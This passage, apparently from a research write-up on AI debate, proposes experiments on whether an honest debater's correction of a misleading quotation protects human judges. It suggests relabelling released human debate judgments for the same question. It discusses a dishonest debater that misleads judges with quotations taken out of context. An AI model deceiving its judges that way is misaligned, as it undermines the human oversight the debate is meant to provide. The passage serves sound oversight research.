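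A smaller experiment could test this directly. Researchers could collect quotations that mislead people who read them alone, and check that people who read the whole document aren't misled. They could then show one group of judges only the quotation. A second group would also see a passage that corrects the misleading impression, and a third would instead see an equally long passage that supports the right answer without addressing the quotation. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether correcting a quotation works better than adding other evidence for the right answer. A fourth group could see the quotation, the correction and the dishonest debater's response, to test whether the correction still works after the dishonest debater responds.

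Researchers could get a first estimate without running new debates. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments over the whole project and released their human data. Someone who had read the stories could label each misleading quotation in the transcripts, noting whether a short correction existed, whether the honest debater used it and what the judge then decided. Comparing the verdicts wouldn't isolate the effect of the correction, because debaters who found it may also have argued better in other ways. But the labels would separate honest debaters who never supplied the context from those who supplied it and still lost.
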